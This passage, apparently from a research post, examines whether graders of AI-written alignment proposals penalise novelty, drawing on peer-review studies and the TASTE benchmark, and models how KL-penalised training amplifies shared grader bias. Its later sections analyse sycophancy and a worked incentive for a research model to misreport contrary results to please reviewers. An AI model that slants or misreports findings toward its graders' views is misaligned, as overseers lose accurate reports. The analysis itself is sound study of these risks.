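A reviewer who values studies by how much they change the reviewer's beliefs will prefer a risky study to a safer one if both are finished and confirm their hypotheses. Before the studies are run, the same reviewer will prefer the safer proposal, because the risky one is less likely to produce a confirming result. Graders who rate an AI's research ideas also judge work before it is done, as grant reviewers do, so the grant studies are probably a better guide to their behaviour than the journal study.

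However, results do not always persuade reviewers. The example assumes that the reviewer accepts a study's 80% accuracy without question. Mahoney's reviewers saw finished results and scored the methods lower when those results were unwelcome.

Authors also filter their own work. Researchers who expect resistance may submit only their strongest unusual papers, so journals would see novel work of above-average quality and accept more of it. The medical school's competition asked for only a few pages, so people had less reason to hold back weak but unusual ideas, and novel proposals might have scored lower because they were worse. Nothing similar filters a policy's ideas at the start of training, so its graders may sometimes be right to mark down the strange ones.

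Scores also depend on how close the reviewer's own work is to the topic. Boudreau and colleagues measured this by comparing the keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's publications. The closest evaluators scored a proposal about one point lower than the most distant ones. This result is much firmer than the one about novelty because the experimenters assigned evaluators at random. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that close experts notice more flaws. If a funder sends novel proposals to specialists and familiar ones to generalists, the novel proposals could score lower because of who reviewed them, even if reviewers don't penalise novelty.

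The novelty penalty did not differ significantly between close and distant evaluators. This is only weak evidence against the theory that specialists mark down novel proposals to protect their own work, because the estimate was so imprecise that a difference of a point or two could have gone undetected.

### New combinations and challenges to a paradigm

A proposal can be new and still accept everything its graders believe. In alignment research, for example, someone might be the first to use an established tool for reading a model's internal states to check an established method of safety training. Someone else might argue that experiments on present models cannot show whether much more capable ones will be safe. This challenges an assumption behind a lot of current work, and researchers who rely on that assumption have more reason to resist it.

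The large studies measure novelty by new combinations of keywords or cited journals. An earlier version of the grant paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), described novel projects as "those deviating from existing research paradigms", but a count of new keyword pairs can't show whether a project does that. Denk and Horstmann's microscope scored in the top 1% for novelty without contradicting any theory of the brain. Conversely, these measures would presumably give the two versions of Mahoney's manuscript about the same novelty score, though only one of them challenged the reviewers' school of thought.

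Some newer studies define novelty in other ways. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) sorts both authors' claims and reviewers' assessments into theoretical, methodological and results-oriented novelty. These categories are useful, but a new theory can still fit comfortably within a paradigm. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) compares the meaning of US education research proposals with that of earlier ones from the same funding division. This measure might detect a challenge to the field if the proposal used different language. But the comparison covers only funded proposals, so it can't show whether reviewers rejected the more novel ones.

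Huang (2026) comes closer in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* by asking which papers later changed the direction of research. Huang uses 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. An algorithm uses the citations between them to give each paper two vectors, one for the work it builds on and one for the work that builds on it. The paper's disruptiveness is 1 minus the cosine similarity of these vectors, so it is zero if they point in the same direction and grows as the later work moves away from the earlier work.

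Reviewers' scores were essentially uncorrelated with this measure (the correlation was within 0.005 of zero). Accepted and rejected papers were also about equally disruptive on average. On this evidence, machine learning reviewers neither penalise nor recognise work that redirects the field.

That result misses many of the cases where a penalty would do the most damage. Huang could calculate the measure for only 62% of the submissions, and the papers without citation records were disproportionately rejected ones that their authors never posted elsewhere. If reviewers persuaded someone to abandon a radical idea, no later research built on it, so it could not count as disruptive. This may happen fairly often, since Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers drop between a third and a half of rejected grant proposals, along with the associated lines of research.

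The most direct evidence on how reviewers treat challenges to a paradigm therefore comes from the small experiments on confirmation bias, such as Mahoney's and the one on obesity treatments. They suggest that reviewers mark such challenges down, but they cover only a few topics, none in AI. Graders could easily reward ideas that look new while marking down ideas that question their assumptions. A policy trained on their grades might then propose a wide variety of unusual combinations of ideas, and score well on every keyword or citation measure of novelty, without ever suggesting that the graders are wrong.

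## How do alignment researchers grade alignment proposals?

Alignment researchers often disagree about which of two alignment proposals is better, but they seem to prefer novel proposals to familiar ones. The evidence comes mainly from TASTE, the benchmark for which Baig and colleagues had researchers grade AI-written proposals. It is the most direct test so far of whether graders mark down unfamiliar ideas, and its results mostly suggest that they don't. However, the test was small and included almost no ideas from outside a few established research areas.

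### How TASTE works

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred a question that might have inspired it, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. After adding some questions of their own and removing weak ones, Baig and colleagues had 45. The model drafted 80 proposals for each question, and a mostly automated selection process cut these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals of roughly 280 words each.

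Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety graded the proposals. They came from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, an independent research centre. Four of them graded the proposals for each question, at first working alone and spending about six minutes on each proposal. They gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for the research direction, the approach and the overall quality, and stated how confident they were. An overall score of 5 meant that the idea was good enough to come from an experienced full-time alignment researcher, 3 that it was typical of a research fellow, and 1 that it was typical of a language model. Counting first and revised scores separately, they gave 1,071 overall scores, of which 49% were a 1 or a 2 and only 20 were a 5.

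For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues wanted pairs in which one proposal was clearly better. Using the scores that graders had revised after talking with a colleague, they kept a pair only if one grader was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. That grader's preference became the pair's label, which they treat as the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Two of the ten graders supplied 65 of the 92 labels and four supplied none, so any pattern in the labels mostly reflects a few people's taste.

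### Little agreement at first

Before discussion, two graders comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Confidence made little difference at this stage, with strongly confident graders agreeing with others 59% of the time and weakly confident ones 56%. Si and colleagues' reviewers agreed almost as little, so low agreement is not unique to alignment.

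Agreement may have been low partly because the proposals were about equally good. The selection process had removed most drafts, and 72% of the overall scores were a 2 or a 3. Graders would probably agree more about a set that included obviously bad proposals, which a policy might produce early in training.

You might think that graders who agree this little can't share a bias. But a shared bias can be almost invisible in individual scores and still dominate the average of many scores. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all graders share and a part that is peculiar to one grader, and that both parts follow a normal distribution. If the shared part makes up a fraction *s* of the variance in one grader's scores, two graders will prefer the same proposal with probability

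1/2 + arcsin(*s*)/π.

For this to equal 53%, *s* must be about 0.09. Now average the scores of *n* graders. The shared part stays the same, while the variance of the individual part shrinks by a factor of *n*, so the shared fraction becomes

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

The shared part then makes up about half of the variance in the average score with 10 graders and about 91% with 100. A reward model trained on many graders' scores approximates this average, so it would mostly learn what the graders have in common. That could be real knowledge of what makes research good or a shared mistake, and the agreement rate doesn't show which. The sample is also too small to rule out a true agreement rate of 50%, in which case the graders' first scores had nothing in common.

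### Why the graders disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the graders' discussions. The AI model Claude Fable 5 then summarised 129 disagreements and sorted them by their main cause:

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical priors, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One grader misread the proposal | 17% |
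| One grader did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both graders found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

(Tractability means how feasible a project is.) The exact shares are uncertain because a model did the sorting, but they suggest that priors influence how alignment researchers grade proposals. About a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work, which have little to do with anyone's view of alignment.

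Priors push grades in a common direction only if nearly all graders share them. Those priors matter most here, but the 23% doesn't measure them because it is based on a count of disagreements, and people don't argue about beliefs they share.

In one of the recorded discussions, two graders differed over novelty when comparing proposals about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. One grader preferred a proposal to check directly whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, calling it a simple first step. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Both kept their first choice after the discussion, though the grader who preferred the simple proposal now rated the two about equally.

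### A preference for novel proposals

If graders marked down unfamiliar ideas, they would tend to choose the less novel proposal in a pair. They did the opposite. Baig and colleagues had five AI models compare the proposals in each pair on three features:

- **Novelty:** which idea was newer relative to the existing literature on AI safety and alignment.
- **Tractability:** which project a competent team of two would be more likely to finish within the fellowship.
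- **Importance:** which project's results would matter more for making advanced AI safer.

They then calculated how these comparisons correlated with the graders' preferences, and with the same models' guesses about what the graders preferred. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Feature, as judged by AI models | Correlation with graders' preferences | Correlation with models' guesses |
|---|---|---|
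| Novelty | 0.36 to 0.51 | −0.22 to 0.12 |
| Tractability | −0.42 to −0.29 | −0.44 to −0.28 |
| Importance | 0.07 to 0.23 | 0.56 to 0.83 |

So the graders tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as more novel and harder to carry out. This looks more like Si and colleagues' results than the novelty penalty in the grant studies. Unlike in Si's study, models rated novelty without access to the graders' scores, so a grader's liking for an idea could not have inflated its novelty rating.

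However, nobody checked whether the models judge novelty well. A model may call a proposal novel because it combines unusual topics, even if a specialist would recognise the idea. The five models' similar results aren't five independent confirmations, because all five judged the same pairs and Baig and colleagues compared their judgments with the same labels.

The correlations are also moderate and imprecise. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation (0.4 squared). With 92 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.4 would run from about 0.21 to 0.56. The real interval is wider because the pairs overlap, with four proposals appearing ten times each. It still seems unlikely that these graders strongly disliked novelty.

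The graders may have rewarded novelty partly because of their instructions. Baig and colleagues told them to penalise ideas that a well-known public paper had already carried out, unless the proposal added something. They also told the graders not to worry if a project did not quite fit into four months, which would weaken any preference for tractable work. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, so a familiar proposal could lose points for sounding typical.

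The more the instructions explain the result, the less we learn from it about researchers' natural taste. But that would also be good news for anyone who wants to train on human grades, because developers could get graders to reward novelty by asking them to. Baig and colleagues did not compare different instructions, so we don't know how much the instructions affected the grades.

### Novel within established areas

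The preference for novelty applies to a narrow range of ideas. All the human-written proposals that Baig and colleagues started with came from three areas of experimental research:

- **AI control:** methods for keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to.
- **Model organisms:** models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so that they can study how the problem arises.
- **Scalable oversight:** techniques for supervising models that are more capable than the people supervising them.

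The selection process narrowed the range further, because the AI agent that chose the three proposals for each question used similarity to the human-written proposals as a sign of quality. Baig and colleagues thought this improved the proposals but made them less novel relative to the human work, so the more novel proposal in a pair could still be quite conventional.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025), an earlier attempt to measure research taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing what to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to do it). TASTE's graders scored both the direction and the approach, but every direction was a kind of experimental safety research. None of them had to grade a proposal that questioned the value of such experiments. Mahoney's results suggest that graders would mark such a proposal down.

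The instructions might also have hidden a bias against such work. Baig and colleagues described a proposal worth a 5 as one that would make a good post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, and they told graders less familiar with this style of research to skim the blog before starting. They also asked for preferences that an experienced alignment researcher in the area would agree with. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it means graders were applying one company's standard and trying to predict what their peers would think. A developer who trained on these labels would be training toward that standard.

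The choice of graders also matters. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that ten people from two organisations may not represent the field, and that some of them graded proposals outside their expertise. None of the ten had more than four years of experience, so the sample probably included few founders of an approach, who would be more likely to show strong confirmation bias.

TASTE's graders knew that a model had written every proposal. This may have lowered their scores overall, but it can't explain why they preferred one proposal to another. In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues submitted two AI-written proposals to the meeting that selects projects for the fellowship, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The two competed with proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.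 Two proposals are far too few to compare AI with human authors, but the trial suggests that at least some AI-written proposals can go through a real selection process without special treatment.

### Can AI models stand in for the graders?

A developer might want to replace human graders with AI models to save money or avoid human bias. TASTE tests whether models can predict which proposal a researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. The others ranged from 41% to 59%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so most are indistinguishable from guessing.

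Baig and colleagues estimated people's agreement with the labels at 77%, by comparing each label with the scores of graders who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied it. Often no single grader had scored both proposals in a pair, so they combined scores from two people. Agreement was 83% when another grader had scored both, but there were only 50 such pairs. People also had an advantage over the models, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not.

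The models had particular trouble when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 judged 69% of pairs correctly when the proposals answered different questions, but only 31% when they answered the same one. The models received the same instructions as the graders, including not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs rose by an average of 17 points. This result comes from just 18 pairs, but it suggests that some of the failures came from a fixable habit rather than a general lack of judgement.

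Some models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed one model's probability by an average of 25 points. Asking models for their own opinion instead of a prediction about the graders raised Opus 5's score from 51% to 62% but lowered Sonnet 5's from 52% to 46%.

A generally capable model does not necessarily agree with these graders. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

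A low score on TASTE does not prove that a model has bad research taste, because the labels record what a few researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which research turned out better. A model that understood alignment better than the graders would also disagree with some of their labels. However, the correlations suggest that the models missed how much novelty mattered to the graders. The models' guesses closely followed their own judgments of importance and were almost unrelated to novelty, even though novelty was a better predictor of the graders' choices. If developers replaced these graders with one of the models, novelty might therefore count for less in the grading.

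Better predictions would not remove the worry about human bias either, because a model that scored 100% on TASTE would reproduce every preference in the labels, including any bias that the graders share. Such a model would reduce the work of human grading but would not provide an independent check on the graders' judgments.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

People can disagree about a conclusion and still agree about whether an argument for it is good. If alignment researchers can do this, their priors might influence their grades less when they grade arguments than when they grade whole proposals. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on questions with no accessible correct answer, including questions in AI safety, decision theory and ethics.

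Researchers collected 951 critiques of short texts and rated each from 0 to 1 on several scales, including centrality and strength. Centrality measures how much the text depends on the claims the critique attacks, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. The product of the two measures how much the critique damages the whole text. For example, a critique that scores 0.5 on both has a product of 0.25, so someone who had been certain that the text was right should now be only 75% sure.

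The raters had to imagine that they had found the text convincing before they read the critique. In Bayesian terms, this gives everyone the same prior, so the rating depends only on what the critique adds. MacCoun argued that reviewers should estimate what an argument adds in the same way whether or not they like the result. Cooper and colleagues designed their scale to try to get people to do this.

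The grading seems to have worked fairly well. In a test on 52 critiques, four people rated every critique and two others rated some of them. The raters' first scores differed from the group's final average by between 0.08 and 0.13, on a measure that combines the scales. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. By the end, they had narrowed the vast majority of large disagreements to 0.3 or less. They also agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct.

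Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different standards for how much detail a critique needs. Disagreement about the conclusion was a much smaller cause, but it mattered more when an argument relied on intuition. One critique opposed the claim that a lack of money does not limit a person's freedom. It compared someone born without legs with someone whose government had removed their legs soon after birth, and argued it would be odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Raters' overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. Cooper and colleagues note that the intuitions people find convincing often fit the conclusions they already accept. This could be a serious problem in alignment, where some arguments depend on intuitions about how systems that don't exist yet would behave.

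The raters may also have agreed because they think alike. Four of the six co-wrote the paper, and Cooper alone supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. The paper acknowledges that other raters might have produced different results. According to Epoch AI, the dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings, so more than half of the critiques must still have only one rating.

Grading arguments separately would not be enough to choose between research proposals, because a grader can accept that an objection to a method is strong and still think the method will work. Whoever assigns the research still has to decide whether to pursue the method. That decision depends on beliefs about how techniques generalise and how future models will behave, and these beliefs caused the largest share of disagreements in TASTE.

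## How could training turn a small bias in grades into convergence?

Training on ratings can turn a slight preference into near-uniform output, because a model's chance of writing a proposal changes exponentially with the proposal's rating. TASTE's graders agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, but training can still amplify whatever they agree about. The output narrows more when the shared bias is stronger and when developers optimise harder. Economists and linguists have described similar effects, and general-purpose language models show some of them, though researchers dispute how much.

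### How ratings change what a model proposes

Developers who train with a KL penalty look for the policy with the highest value of

average rating − β × KL divergence from the starting policy,

where β is the weight of the penalty. To find this policy, imagine moving a little probability from one proposal to another. If the policy is already the best one, no such move can improve it. That is true only if

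rating − β × log(trained probability / starting probability)

is the same for every proposal. Rearranging gives

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(rating / β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short formal proof. The formula is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

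Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two proposals of equal quality, and a grader rates one of them 0.6 points higher. If β is 0.2, the trained model is exp(0.6/0.2), or about 20, times as likely to write the higher-rated one. If β is 0.05, the same 0.6-point preference makes it exp(0.6/0.05), or about 163,000, times as likely.

The formula assumes that the reward model reproduces the ratings exactly and that training finds the best policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that both assumptions hold only approximately in real training, so the results below indicate a tendency and are not a forecast.

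### A line of research approaches

The same formula shows what happens to a whole range of proposals. Place each proposal on a line of approaches, such as one that runs from pure theory to experiments on present models. Call its position *d* and its quality *q*. Suppose that before training both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and that neither depends on the other. A grader whose own position is *m* gives the rating

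rating = *q* − (λ/2)(*d* − *m*)²,

where λ is the strength of the grader's bias.

For illustration, suppose *m* = 1 and λ = 0.3. A proposal at the grader's own position loses nothing, one at 0 loses 0.15 points, and one at −1 loses 0.6. This bias is fairly mild and accounts for about 12% of the variance in the grader's ratings. A grader comparing a random proposal at 1 with a random proposal at −1 would prefer the one at 1 about 66% of the time.

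The starting distribution of *d* is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2). Training multiplies this by exp(−(*k*/2)(*d* − *m*)²), where *k* = λ/β. The product is another normal distribution, with

mean = *km*/(1 + *k*) and variance = 1/(1 + *k*).

Quality keeps a variance of 1, but its mean rises from 0 to 1/β. Different penalty weights then give these results:

| Penalty weight β | Mean position | Standard deviation of position | Proposals below −1 | Mean quality |
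|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 8% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 4% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.38 | Under one in a million | 20 |

At β = 0.2, the model almost never writes proposals far from the grader's position. At β = 0.05, it would probably not write even one in a million proposals.

Developers might not notice the range of approaches narrowing, because quality rises at the same time. At β = 0.2 the average rating goes up by about 5.2 points, and only 4% of that increase comes from proposals moving closer to the grader's views. Developers would not see the narrowing in the KL divergence either, since about 97% of the divergence comes from the improvement in quality, so they would have to measure the range of approaches directly.

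The example is no longer realistic by the last column, since no research model will improve by 20 standard deviations. If developers stopped after quality had risen by one standard deviation, 8% of proposals would still fall below −1, and if they stopped after two, 4% would. That is a real loss, but plenty of unfamiliar proposals would survive. I expect the narrowing to be worse where quality has a ceiling. Once a model writes the best proposals it can, more training can raise its ratings only by moving its proposals closer to the grader's views.

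A grader with moderate views would also narrow the range of proposals. If *m* = 0, the mean position doesn't change, but the standard deviation shrinks as much as before. At β = 0.2, the share of proposals more than one unit from the middle falls from 32% to 11%.

### Noise, shared bias and a taste for novelty

As in the calculation for TASTE, averaging many ratings removes the graders' independent errors but not a bias they share. If all the graders have the same *m* and λ, each takes 0.6 points off a proposal at −1, so their average rating is also 0.6 points lower. *k* does not depend on the number of ratings, so collecting more only makes the reward model reproduce the graders' bias more accurately.

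Graders can prefer familiar proposals most of the time and still produce a reward model that favours unfamiliar ones. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and in the standard model of such choices the reward difference is the log-odds of the graders' preference. Shapira and colleagues show that a few strong preferences can therefore outweigh many weak ones. Suppose graders compare 100 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar proposals. In 95 pairs they choose the familiar one 52% of the time, and in the other five they choose the unfamiliar one 99% of the time. The average log-odds in favour of the familiar proposals is

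(95 × 0.08 − 5 × 4.60)/100 ≈ −0.15,

so the reward model favours the unfamiliar ones on average. An occasional unorthodox proposal that nearly everyone recognises as excellent could do a lot to offset a mild bias.

If graders reward distance from their own position, λ is negative, and training pushes proposals away from that position and spreads them out. With λ = −0.1 and β = 0.2, the mean position moves to −1 and the standard deviation grows to 1.41. Developers can safely reward novelty only up to a limit. Once λ falls to −β, the KL penalty can no longer hold the policy back, and the policy does best by writing ever stranger proposals.

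Some training methods already use milder versions of this idea. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists one that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness, and another that keeps rare but good responses in the training data.

TASTE's graders tended to prefer proposals that AI models rated as more novel, so λ may well be negative for some kinds of novelty. But a grader can have a different λ for each way proposals differ. Training could then make proposals more varied in how they combine methods but more alike in what they assume.

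### Many rounds and many generations

A KL penalty that looks strict can still allow substantial narrowing if developers train repeatedly. Suppose each round starts from the previous round's policy and measures the KL divergence from that policy. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(rating/β) again, so *n* rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty weight of β/*n*. Four rounds at β = 0.2 match one round at β = 0.05, which cuts the share of proposals below −1 from 16% to under one in a million. Developers could prevent this build-up by always measuring the divergence from the original model.

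Something similar can happen without ratings when learners learn from each other. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studied chains in which each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's speech and then speaks to the next. All the learners share a prior about which languages are likely and use Bayes' theorem to combine it with what they hear.

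If learners pick each language with the probability they assign to it, the chain converges to the prior, whatever language the first person spoke. But if they always pick the most probable language, the chain can greatly exaggerate the prior.

Griffiths and Kalish work through an example with two languages, L1 and L2. Suppose the prior gives L1 a 60% chance, the languages agree about half of all objects, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. Each learner hears about one object. Learners who sample end up speaking L1 60% of the time, which matches the prior.

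Learners who pick the most probable language do something different. Half the time, what they hear fits both languages equally well, so they fall back on the prior and choose L1. A learner taught by an L2 speaker therefore switches to L1 52.5% of the time, while a learner taught by an L1 speaker switches to L2 only 2.5% of the time. In the long run, the share who speak L1 is

52.5/(52.5 + 2.5) ≈ 95%.

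Any prior between 50% and 95% would give the same result, because even a barely perceptible preference for L1 decides every case where the evidence is ambiguous.

In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish (2007) reports an experiment in which people learned a mathematical relationship from earlier participants' answers. With each successive learner, the answers moved closer to the learners' own biases, as the theory predicts.

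Alignment research could form such a chain if new models or new researchers learned mainly from papers that earlier models had written. Many alignment results are ambiguous, so shared assumptions would often determine how people read them. But the learners in the chain model never check anything. A researcher who can run a decisive experiment need not rely on the prior, so the comparison is weaker for crisp tasks than for fuzzy ones.

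### Yes-men and slanted news

The economics paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) argues that workers tend to give opinions that match their supervisor's when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective judgment, even if neither side enjoys flattery.

*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias post about the paper, explains the basic model. A boss wants to know a number, such as the best setting for a machine, and has a rough estimate of it. A worker can get a better estimate by working hard. Nobody will learn the true number, so the boss can judge the worker only by how close their two estimates are.

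If the worker knows nothing about the boss's estimate, the best way to match it is to estimate the true number as well as possible, so the scheme rewards honest work. If the worker gets a hint about the boss's estimate, he earns more by shifting his report toward the hint. A worker who learns the boss's estimate exactly will repeat it, and the boss learns nothing. Prendergast concludes that firms that want honest reports may do better without incentive pay.

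A research model faces the same incentive when nobody can check its proposals against the truth. It can also learn its grader's position more easily than the worker can learn the boss's, because training on ratings gradually reveals it. Overcoming Bias objects that Prendergast's theory implies bosses should hide their opinions, but real bosses tend to announce them. Alignment researchers publish theirs in papers and blog posts, which a language model can read before it receives any ratings.

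The trade-off between effort and honesty may be avoidable. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that with optimally designed contracts, Prendergast's worker will both work hard and report truthfully. But ordinary training on ratings is much more like the simple scheme that rewards closeness to the manager's view.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) reaches a similar conclusion about news. Readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is will reasonably trust it more when its reports fit what they expected. Newspapers that want a good reputation therefore slant their reports toward readers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off, including the readers. These newspapers are in the same position as an author writing for a Bayesian reviewer. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains that this slant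 can arise even if readers have no desire to hear that they are right.

In the earlier example, a reviewer who was 90% sure of a hypothesis gave about 60 points to a study that confirmed it and 34 to one that contradicted it. A model whose result contradicted the hypothesis could gain 26 points by misreporting that result, if the reviewer did not suspect it.

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when readers receive independent evidence about the truth. To see why, suppose the reviewer sometimes discovers the right answer and then gives 100 points for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 80% sure of its contrary result expects 80 points for honesty in those cases and 20 for misreporting. If the reviewer discovers the answer with probability *c*, honesty pays when

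60*c* > 26(1 − *c*),

which means when *c* is above about 30%. The reviewer does not have to check everything, but on questions that nobody can check, the incentive to misreport remains.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also find that competition between independently owned newspapers can reduce bias. Competition between research models would help less if their developers trained them on ratings from the same small group of experts.

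### A preference for familiar text

These theories matter little unless ratings of language models are consistently biased. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that they are, and call this typicality bias. People seem to prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no more accurate.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability assigned to its text by a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained on human preferences. More typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

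Zhang and colleagues then put this weight into the formula for training with a KL penalty. Among equally good answers, the result is

trained probability ∝ (starting probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

The ratio α/β has the same role here as λ/β in the worked example. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 60% and 40% before training. If γ = 4, training changes these to about 84% and 16%. As γ grows, the probability of the more typical answer approaches 100%.

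The evidence that raters prefer typical answers is strong, but the reason is less certain. Typical answers may also be clearer or better organised, so raters could reasonably find them more helpful even when they are no more correct. The raters were also judging general answers, not research, and a person could prefer familiar wording without preferring a familiar school of thought.

More data of the same kind would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can keep a preference for conventional responses. But it also finds that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, does not always reduce diversity. Depending on the model and the data, the model's output can be more varied than the examples.

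Models also seem to retain many ideas that they no longer offer by default. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response, their creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. In one comparison in their paper, *Verbalized Sampling*, this method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. A researcher who wanted unfamiliar proposals might therefore get some by changing the prompt, as long as training had made them rare but not vanishingly unlikely.

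### How alike are models' answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves and each other. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They scored the similarity of two responses by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

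These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar we should expect such responses to be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed this threshold two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. But neither team had a matched set of human answers, which might also be quite repetitive.

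Schaeffer and colleagues also found strong concentration in the content of models' answers. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest included many rarer comparisons, such as to a pickpocket or a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this result overstates how repetitive models are in general.

This evidence also can't show that human ratings caused the similarity, because Jiang and colleagues compared finished models with each other rather than comparing each model before and after preference training. They suggest shared training data and text written by other models as possible causes. They also had 25 people judge each response or pair of responses, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed. Developers who rely on reward models in a field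 as divided as alignment may lose information about those divisions.

### Agreement as a learned habit

The closest parallel to a model that confirms its graders' views is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues used the formula above to work out when training makes sycophancy worse. Training changes the frequency of any behaviour by

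covariance of the behaviour with exp(rating/β) ÷ average of exp(rating/β),

with both quantities measured on the starting model's responses. A behaviour becomes more common if it is overrepresented among highly rated responses. Since small values of β give enormous weight to the very highest ratings, a few brilliant responses that also agree with the user can increase sycophancy even if agreement lowers the average rating. The change is small if the starting model almost always agrees or almost never does.

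To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average.

They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and made the answers more truthful on the others. The answers therefore shifted in the direction of the bias in the scores, as the theory predicts. The experiment also shows that optimising for ratings often improves answers, since the reward models scored the correction higher on most questions.

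Developers could in principle cancel the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest deduction that keeps sycophancy from rising, but they did not test it in training. The deduction requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, which would be difficult for research proposals. A proposal can accept its graders' assumptions without mentioning them, and nobody knows in advance which of those assumptions are false.

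Sycophancy differs from convergence because a sycophantic model finds the belief in the user's message, so it can agree with people on both sides of a dispute. A research model might propose theory to theorists and experiments to experimentalists. Its overall output would look diverse, but each researcher would mostly get their own views back. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a request also rates the responses, because raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. They have not tested this, but research teams that set their own questions and grade the resulting proposals would be in that position.

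## What happens when AI is trained on researchers' taste?

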